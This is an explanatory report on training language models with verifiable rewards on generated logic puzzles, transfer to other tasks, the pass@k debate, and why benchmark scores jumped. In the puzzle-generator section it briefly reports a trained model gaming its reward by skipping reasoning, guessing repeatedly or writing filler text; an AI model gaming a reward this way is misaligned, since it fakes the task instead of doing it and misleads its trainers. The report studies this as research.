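The small networks show that a thousand puzzles can be enough to learn from, but they don't show what similar practice would do for a general language model. In 2025 several research groups tested this by generating thousands of new logic puzzles and using RLVR to train open language models that were bad at them. These tests come closest to an experiment on what drives progress, because the puzzles are as easy to check before the training as after it.

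### How a generator makes a puzzle

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, used a classic type of puzzle called knights and knaves. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A simple generator could produce this puzzle as follows:

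1. **Sample a solution.** The program picks a type for each person at random, here Zoey as a knave and Oliver as a knight.
2. **Derive the puzzle.** It gives each knight a random true statement and each knave a random false one.
3. **Check that the solution is unique.** If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave, her statement is false, and Oliver is a knight. Only one combination works, and the program keeps the puzzle.
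4. **Set the difficulty.** More people or more complicated statements make the puzzle harder. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight.
5. **Mark the answer.** The program compares the model's answer with the stored solution.

The last step is a little harder than it looks, because the program has to find the answer in the model's text. Xie and colleagues gave 1 point for the required layout and took 1 away for any other. A correct answer then earned 2 points, an answer with a mistake lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. The reasoning was harder to check than the answers, and under early versions of these rules the model learned to skip it, guess repeatedly, or write filler such as "thinking process here". The researchers had to tighten the rules several times.

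Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On the same test, GPT-4o averaged 37%, and DeepSeek-R1, which is almost a hundred times as large as Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 81%. During the first 1,000 training steps, the trained model's responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 as it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, though no one had shown it examples of doing so.

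The model also solved 67% of the eight-person puzzles, up from 1%, without having practised on any that large. Those puzzles need longer deductions but no new rules. Its accuracy also rose on competition mathematics, a more demanding test of transfer, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so even the 125% rise could mean only a few more correct answers if the model started with a low score.

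### Training on dozens of puzzle types

Two other projects trained models on many types of puzzle at once. *SynLogic*, from MiniMax and two Hong Kong universities, used about 16,000 problems for a 7-billion-parameter model and 33,000 harder ones for a 32-billion-parameter model. To keep the problems within a useful range of difficulty, its developers required that DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini solve the hardest ones at least once in ten attempts and that ordinary chat models fail the easiest ones at least half the time. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a project led by ByteDance, includes 36 types of puzzle, all with a verifier and 30 with a generator.

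| Training | Model | Before | After | Another model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, knights and knaves | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 89% | o1: 42% |
| *SynLogic*, 27 types | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 44.4% | – |
| *SynLogic*, 35 types | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 52.9% | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, 36 types | Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 62.6% | o1: 54.9% |

The starting scores for *SynLogic* exaggerate the gain somewhat, because they come from base models that had not learned to follow instructions. The gain is still very large when measured from the instruction-tuned versions, which scored 9.0% and 12.0%.

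In *Enigmata*, most of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each puzzle eight times, then trained their model to imitate correct solutions, along with worked solutions to mathematics problems. This raised its puzzle score from 12.6% to 46.6%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 49.2%. The model then had little left to gain from imitation, but reinforcement learning with a verifier added another 16 points and took it well past DeepSeek-R1.

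Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on eight of the *SynLogic* puzzle types, including Minesweeper and Norinori, although the developers had made them easier. The 32-billion-parameter model improved across the full set of 35. Both models had a verifier and plenty of problems, so the smaller one probably succeeded too rarely on those eight types to learn from them.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar failure with Light Up, in which the player places lamps to light every cell of a grid. When they trained on all the puzzle types together, reinforcement learning failed on Light Up unless the model had first imitated solutions to it. In Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model did equally well without first imitating solutions.

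A faulty verifier may partly explain the failure on Light Up. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which used a corrected version of the collection, found that the original verifier accepted only one stored solution to each Light Up puzzle, although others were valid. If Chen and colleagues trained with that verifier, their model would have received no reward for some correct answers. The later project also removed the crosswords, because the original developers had assembled them by machine and padded them with made-up letters.

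Language models can write verifiers too, but *AutoLogi* (2025) found errors in about 3% of the results from these verifiers. A puzzle that is easy to check in principle can therefore come with an unreliable verifier, so verifiability varies more between these collections than the simplest version of the experiment assumes.

### Transfer to other puzzles

If practice only helped with the puzzles in the training set, developers would have to target every puzzle separately. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 generators with verifiers, partly to investigate whether practice also helps with other puzzles. The tasks include algebra, geometry, graph problems, logic and games.

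They first tested leading models on the harder settings without training them on the puzzles. The best reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 63.5%, and the best non-reasoning model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5%. This 22-point gap suggests that training in reasoning helps with puzzles generally. Even the strongest models scored below 50% on games and on the "cognition" tasks, which often require reading a spatial pattern from text. The models' developers may have trained them on similar puzzles, so these scores do not establish what a model can do without practice.

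To test transfer within a category, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several tasks and tested it on another task from the same category. Its accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic and 2.0 in cognition. In games, it rose from zero to 3.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that training can create an entirely new ability, but with three runs of 50 problems each, 3.3% is only five correct answers out of 150.

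Transfer between families was sometimes much larger. The table shows some of the results for the same small model.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
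| Games | ARC | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Training on games helped with algebra, but training on algebra or logic hardly changed the results on games. The second result is the relevant one for neglected puzzles. Some of the large gains may also come from better formatting, since the model quickly learned the required format and the checking program may be unable to read a correct answer in the wrong one.

In *Enigmata*, training helped much less with unfamiliar puzzles than with the types the model had practised. Chen and colleagues also tested their model on KORBench, a separate collection of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, where its score rose by 10 points, from 54.7% to 65.0%. On the types of puzzle it had practised, the score rose by 50 points.

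How much training on generated puzzles improves a model's performance on other tasks also depends on what the model already knows. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of about the same size on generated mathematics tasks. Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics benchmark, but Llama-3.2-3B gained only 1.1.

Adding puzzles to a training mix seems to do little harm to a model's mathematics and coding. *SynLogic* compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other on those plus logic puzzles. The version with puzzles scored 28.6% on a hard set of reasoning tasks, compared with 18.5% for the version without, and about a point higher on both the AIME and a coding test.

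### Does training add new abilities?

A higher score can mean that a model now solves puzzles that were beyond it. It can also mean that the model finds an answer on its first attempt that it would previously have found only after many. Researchers try to distinguish these with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the usual estimate is:

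```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. If 2 of 200 attempts are right, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is about 10%, and pass@100 is 75%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves each of two puzzles once in 50 attempts, and training raises its success rate to 80% on one puzzle but lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@k is then:

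| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of one mathematics benchmark before training than after it. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach, but left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond that limit.

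NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) supports the opposite conclusion. It reports that after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model solved puzzles that the base model had failed at every attempt. Pass@k can reveal this kind of result because more attempts, within the range tested, would not have helped the base model. The base model may still have had some chance of success, since a model that fails 256 times in a row could have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%.

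The two findings can both be true, because Yue and colleagues did not test logic puzzles. A base model has been trained on a lot of mathematics and code and may often stumble on a correct solution, whereas training may have more to add on a puzzle with unfamiliar rules. Training on easier versions of a puzzle, or on related puzzles, can also get a model to solve it occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to build on. Stojanovski and colleagues found that starting gradually helped on a simple task, spelling words backwards. A model that began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones as it improved ended up better at even the longest words than one trained on all lengths from the beginning.

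Pass@k is also a poor measure for puzzles with few possible answers. Random guessing solves a two-person knights-and-knaves puzzle 25% of the time, so 16 guesses have a 99% chance of including the right answer. Even with eight people, 256 guesses have a 63% chance. A base model could therefore score well without reasoning, and comparing it with the trained model would understate what training added. Yue and colleagues addressed this by reading the working for some of the hardest mathematics problems. For most of the correctly answered problems they examined, at least one solution was sound. Pass@k is much more trustworthy for a full Sudoku grid, which random guessing has almost no chance of solving.

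The evidence agrees that a stronger model's solutions can expand what a weaker model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, expanded models' abilities with only a few such solutions. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 mathematics problems at the edge of a model's ability or just beyond it, trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to them, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

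Reinforcement learning may not have to narrow a model's range. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four types of logic puzzle and no mathematics, then gave it 32 attempts at each problem on hard mathematics tests. With a version of the training that encouraged novelty, the model scored 54.5% on one test, compared with 48.5% for a model that had only imitated puzzle solutions.

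The dispute matters less than it may seem for explaining why models were bad at puzzles, because most users and benchmarks take a model's first answer. If practice raises a model's success rate from 2% to 80%, a lack of practice can explain the original failure, even though the model could already solve the puzzle occasionally.

### Generated games in 2026

By 2026, researchers were applying the same approach to games. *Player-1* (2026) trained models with 9 and 35 billion parameters on 16 synthetic games, and their scores rose fastest early in the 200 steps of reinforcement learning. But the paper measured this progress on the training games, so the scores do not show how well the models would play new ones.

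*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested new games directly. The player draws a path through a grid without being told the rules. An automated system invents the rules and builds the levels. For each rule, it has two programs written separately and compares which paths they allow, which is likely to reveal a mistake in either one. It also discards levels that are too easy to solve at random or have too many solutions. These filters removed 97% of the candidate levels, so even here a good puzzle was much harder to produce than to check.

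Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 22 games and tested it on 17 private ones with different rules. Its score, calculated with a version of the ARC-AGI-3 formula, rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100. On four outside tests of similar reasoning, it gained an average of 4.1 percentage points. These results show some transfer to new rules, but not much. The original model scored 6.4 when it could reason at length, which the trained version could not do in this test. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained nothing from the same training.

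The leading models were far ahead but still did badly. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 36.4, and GPT-6 Astra scored 27.6. Astra had scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the Standard harness. Astra's two scores are not directly comparable because the games and human baselines differ, but they suggest that success at one set of games with hidden rules does not guarantee success at another.

### Was a lack of practice the cause?

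The 2025 experiments suggest that many of the early failures probably happened because models hadn't been trained on such puzzles, rather than because the puzzles were too hard. A small research team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 knights and knaves puzzles, which a program could generate, and raised its score from half of GPT-4o's to more than twice GPT-4o's.

Neglect is probably only part of the explanation, though. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% on the *Enigmata* puzzles, while GPT-4o scored 14.2%. DeepSeek disclosed training R1 on some logic data but far more mathematics, so much of R1's lead probably came from reasoning skills it learned elsewhere. The 34 points that Chen and colleagues' model gained by imitating R1 also depend partly on those skills.

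The experiments also can't show how much the verifier contributed, because none of them gave a model the same amount of practice in a domain where answers can't be checked easily.

Applying the results to frontier models is harder still. Small models start with low scores and can gain a lot from basic improvements, such as following the rules or keeping track of a grid. Frontier models may have different weaknesses. When Ning and colleagues told models the hidden rules of their games, Claude Opus 5's score on the public test games rose from 59.9 to 97.8, so its main difficulty had been discovering the rules. Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it could not play well even when it knew them. Training that helps a small model play by known rules may therefore do little for a frontier model that already can.

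Transfer may also depend on model size. Chen and colleagues found no general benefit to mathematics from puzzle training in their 32-billion-parameter model, so they tried ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters. They repeated its reinforcement learning with 20,000 puzzles added, and the score rose from 86.7% to 87.5% on the 2024 AIME and from 74.0% to 75.9% on the 2025 AIME. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gains amount to about a quarter of a problem and just over half a problem. Chen and colleagues call this a "free lunch", but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

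This is one of the few published experiments on puzzle training in a large commercial model, but its comparison model had already trained on 22 types of puzzle. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more puzzles. It also measures that effect on mathematics and science rather than on puzzles. To find out how much of a frontier model's puzzle skill comes from deliberate training on puzzles, a developer would have to train a model without any puzzles and publish its scores.

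## Why was progress slow and then sudden?

A lack of practice can explain why models were bad at a puzzle, but not why their scores stayed near zero for years and then rose sharply. François Chollet noted, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), that scores on the first ARC set took four years to reach 5%, and then o3-preview scored 75.7%.

That comparison leaves out the models in between. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) includes a fuller list of scores by ARC Prize's other co-founder, Mike Knoop, with 21% for o1-preview, 32% for o1 and about 50% for o1 Pro. OpenAI released all three in the last four months of 2024, so progress did become much faster, but it came in several steps.

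More than one cause may have made progress slow and then sudden. The possible causes differ in where we should expect jumps and what should come before them.

### All-or-nothing marking

Most puzzle tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose that a puzzle takes a fixed number of steps, that one mistake spoils it, and that mistakes are independent of each other. Then:

```
chance of solving the puzzle = (chance of getting one step right) ^ (number of steps)
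```

The table shows the result for 20 steps and for 56, the average number of blanks in a Sudoku-Extreme grid.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 56 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.0004% |
| 90% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 36% | 6% |
| 99% | 82% | 57% |

Steady improvement can look like years of failure followed by a breakthrough, because every step must be right to solve a puzzle. On the 20-step puzzle, raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 90% raises its solve rate by only 11 percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% adds another 70. On the 56-step puzzle, a model that gets 90% of steps right still almost always fails.

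This argument comes from a dispute about language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. (Jason Wei, the lead author, later proposed verifier's law.) A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that many of these jumps in ability came from the researchers' choice of metric.

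"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family in two ways. When an answer had to be entirely right, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When wrong digits were counted instead, the improvement was smooth. On a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models got some right, which a short test can easily miss. For example, a model able to solve 0.3% of ARC tasks would score zero on a set of 100 about three times in four. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two metrics, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

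Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since updated), find this less conclusive than it seems. Counting wrong digits is a doubtful measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Some abilities also appear suddenly under metrics that give partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that performance on certain tasks rose sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even on a continuous metric. Progress on the first ARC set does not seem to have come from crossing such a threshold, because base models still did poorly on it in 2026 when they answered without extended reasoning.

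Berti and colleagues also describe two studies that cast doubt on whether the jumps are a property of AI progress as a whole. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random starting values. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a sharp jump could depend on which run the researchers happened to plot. This may matter for puzzles too, since HRM's maze scores varied enormously between runs. A curve drawn through a few famous models also leaves gaps that a larger sample would fill in. Sun and Wang analysed 5,755 published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump in any of them.

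All-or-nothing marking makes the rise on ARC look more abrupt, but it leaves a large improvement to explain. If a puzzle took 20 steps, GPT-4o's 5% would correspond to 86% success per step, and the released o3's 53% to 97%. Errors per step would have fallen from 14% to 3%, more than fourfold, in less than a year, and the factor would be similar for puzzles of 10 or 50 steps. Near the top of the scale, this marking understates progress, since going from 90% to 99% requires errors to fall about tenfold, so it can't explain the 96% on ARC-AGI-2.

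Partial credit would not have turned every failure into steady progress either. On Sudoku-Bench's 9×9 grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed fewer than two correct digits on average before its first mistake, so it was far from a solution. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model usually either missed how a game worked or played it efficiently, which fits a single missing insight better than a long chain of small errors. The metric exaggerated the jump in those games mainly through its squared scoring.

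*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests ways to check an apparent jump, such as using a continuous score, separating tasks by difficulty, varying the prompt, and looking for an internal measure that moves earlier. Someone with the models' old ARC answers could count correct cells instead of correct grids. This measure would still be crude, because in many tasks copying the input gets most cells right.

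### Learning without any early successes

Reinforcement learning can make the model itself improve suddenly. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model learns nothing while all its attempts fail. After a few successes, training makes similar attempts more likely, which leads to more successes on more problems. If each update uses 768 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts produces a success about every 13 updates, while one that succeeds once in 100 produces nearly eight per update.

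Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *RL Grokking Recipe* using DELTA, a set of programming problems designed to control what a model had seen. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories, so solutions written in it could not have been in a model's training data.

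In one family of problems, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved none of these problems even with 128 attempts at each. If that means 128 attempts at all 100 test problems, its average chance of success was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 similar problems with three kinds of reward:

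- **All-or-nothing.** The model earned a reward only if its factory handled every test case correctly. It made no progress.
- **Partial credit.** The reward was the share of test cases that the factory handled correctly. The model improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions.
- **Partial credit first, then all-or-nothing.** After the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts were fully correct for about 450 updates. Success then shot up to nearly 100%.

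Researchers call this kind of delayed, abrupt improvement *grokking*. It also occurred with a larger model from another family and with other types of problems.

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau. When they saved successful attempts and reused them in later training, the jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also helped, but made training less stable. Practice on easier problems worked only if the problems were of the right kind. A family of problems about matching patterns on the tape prepared the model for the target problems, but an equally difficult family about reading the tape as a number did not.

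On one harder family of problems, the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit. A jump on one kind of problem also did not guarantee success on related ones. After training on programs that simulate a bouncing ball, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar features in some new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, but it scored near zero on periodic paths that required a different idea.

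DELTA gives a reason why progress might be faster in one domain than in another with an equally reliable verifier. A program usually has many test cases, so a trainer can give partial credit to one that passes only some of them. A partly correct Sudoku grid is a less useful guide to how close the solver is to a solution. DELTA's result supports Wei's criterion of a continuous reward, although partial credit alone was not enough.

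However, DELTA's plateaus lasted days at most. A thousand updates took about three days on 16 graphics processors, so 450 updates took little more than a day. Outsiders can compare released models, but they can't see plateaus within a commercial training run. Such a plateau could contribute to a jump between two releases, but it can't explain five years of low ARC scores across several generations of models.

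By 2024, a lack of early rewards also seems unlikely to have been an obstacle on the first ARC set. If GPT-4o had solved every task 5% of the time, more than half of all groups of 16 attempts would have included a success. Its successes were probably concentrated on the easier tasks, but training could still have started with those. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that random play occasionally wins the benchmark's opening levels, which are deliberately easy. The explanation fits better where a small model almost never succeeds, as on the *SynLogic* puzzle types that the smaller model failed on.

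### A new method that helped in several domains

If one general advance caused the jumps, they should occur in several domains at about the same time. The best candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has since risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. This suggests that AI progress in general became faster rather than making one very large jump. The sudden rise on ARC is consistent with this, because a combined score can rise steadily while individual tests jump at different times.

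Two launches seem to allow a direct comparison between puzzles and mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to Our World in Data, it gives no partial credit either.

| Launch | Test | Best earlier score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 50% (o1 Pro) | 76–87% |
| o3, December 2024 | FrontierMath | 2% | 25% |
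| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) | 97.6% |

O3 raised the scores on ARC and FrontierMath at once, and Interconnects reports large gains in programming from the same announcement. A general improvement in reasoning is the simplest explanation for gains in three such different domains. The version OpenAI released four months later was weaker on both tests, scoring 53% on ARC and about 10% on FrontierMath (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The announced and later FrontierMath results may not be directly comparable, since BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as saying that one test may have used 180 problems and the other 290. Even the lower scores were far above GPT-4o's 5% on ARC and the earlier record of 2% on FrontierMath.

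OpenAI may have targeted both tests, though. It trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI also commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and had access to nearly all of their solutions. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but it means the tests were not two independent domains that the company had left alone.

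A later result in mathematics is some evidence that the model wasn't recalling memorised answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of 48 Tier 4 problems over two runs. It solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (11%). With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but memorisation would tend to produce the opposite pattern. The result doesn't rule out practice on similar problems.

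The ARC-AGI-3 games and FrontierMath Tier 4 were both nearly saturated when GPT-6 Astra launched, but most of the progress in mathematics came before the progress on the games. OpenAI reports that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0% on Tier 4, when its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using OpenAI's own context management, but beat the best earlier model on Tier 4 by only about four problems.

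Even the date when AI models reached top scores in mathematics depends partly on the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A wrong answer key can lower a good model's score, and correcting it can then look like sudden progress.

Astra's other gains were uneven. It scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, up from Sol's 22.4%, but it hardly improved on Sol's score on LifeSciBench, a life sciences test. At chess, it only matched a Google model released seven months earlier. One advance could have contributed to all these results, but its effect would have to depend on differences in training, harnesses, or how much room each test left for improvement.

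Switching off extended reasoning isolates its effect better, because the model's training stays the same. Reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5.2 on pencil puzzles and to Gemini 3 Flash at chess. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect, since a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it can't. Still, extended reasoning helped with both puzzles and chess, and earlier models did not have it, so it is a plausible reason why several domains improved after 2024.

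### Tests that start near zero by design

People who build benchmarks want problems that current models can't solve. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the gap between AI and human ability, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that this gap, by definition, keeps changing. The organisers released early versions of the games and used AI tests to check their design before the launch. They also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. The near-zero scores in March 2026 therefore resulted partly from how the organisers chose the games.

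FrontierMath is an even clearer case, because it came out only six weeks before OpenAI announced the 25% score, so the public saw almost no slow phase. The 2% showed how earlier models did on a new and very difficult test, not how long progress in mathematics had been slow. Many easier mathematics tests would have shown improvement during the same years.

ARC's first set is different, because Chollet designed it in 2019, before anyone could have selected tasks that GPT-4 failed. But selection can also happen after a test is designed. ARC became famous because it was one of the few tests from that time that stayed unsolved, so its flat curve, though real, isn't representative of those tests.

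Tests with many levels of difficulty make gradual progress easier to see. Judging by o1's scores, *ZebraLogic* would have looked solved if it had contained only its small puzzles, and hopeless if it had contained only very large ones. As models improve, scores rise at one puzzle size after another, even though the score at any one size can jump.

Selection can explain why scores on a test start near zero, but not why they then rise quickly, since scores on a sufficiently hard test could stay near zero for years. Growing attention may explain part of the rise. The 2020 ARC competition offered $20,000 in prizes. That grew to $100,000 in both 2022 and 2023, more than $1 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2026. Paper submissions nearly doubled, from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. Within four months of the new games' release, OpenAI had investigated its low score and published a better harness configuration.

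Low scores help make a benchmark famous, and fame gives developers a reason to work on it, so the slow phase may help cause the fast one. If so, an equally hard but obscure puzzle should stay unsolved for longer. The near-perfect scores on Snowflake Sudoku may be a counterexample.

### Which causes can outsiders tell apart?

Outsiders can test the effect of marking if they have the models' answers and a sensible way to give partial credit. They can test the effect of selection with puzzles of many sizes, preferably by running old and new models on the same set. They can test the effects of test-time reasoning and the harness by changing one setting while keeping the model the same, as ARC Prize did when it tested Astra in two harnesses.

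Separating better general training from practice on similar puzzles is much harder. Both happen before a model's release, and both can raise scores on new problems. A simultaneous rise in several domains is evidence for a general cause only if the developer did not target those domains together, which outsiders usually can't establish. The timing on ARC-AGI-1 is especially unhelpful, because the million-dollar competition opened in June 2024 and brought the puzzles more attention, and the first reasoning models introduced a better method that September.

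Published scores also can't show whether a commercial model went through a plateau and then a jump, as in DELTA. Finding out would require the model's success rate on each type of puzzle at many points during training, and a record of when the developer added those puzzles.
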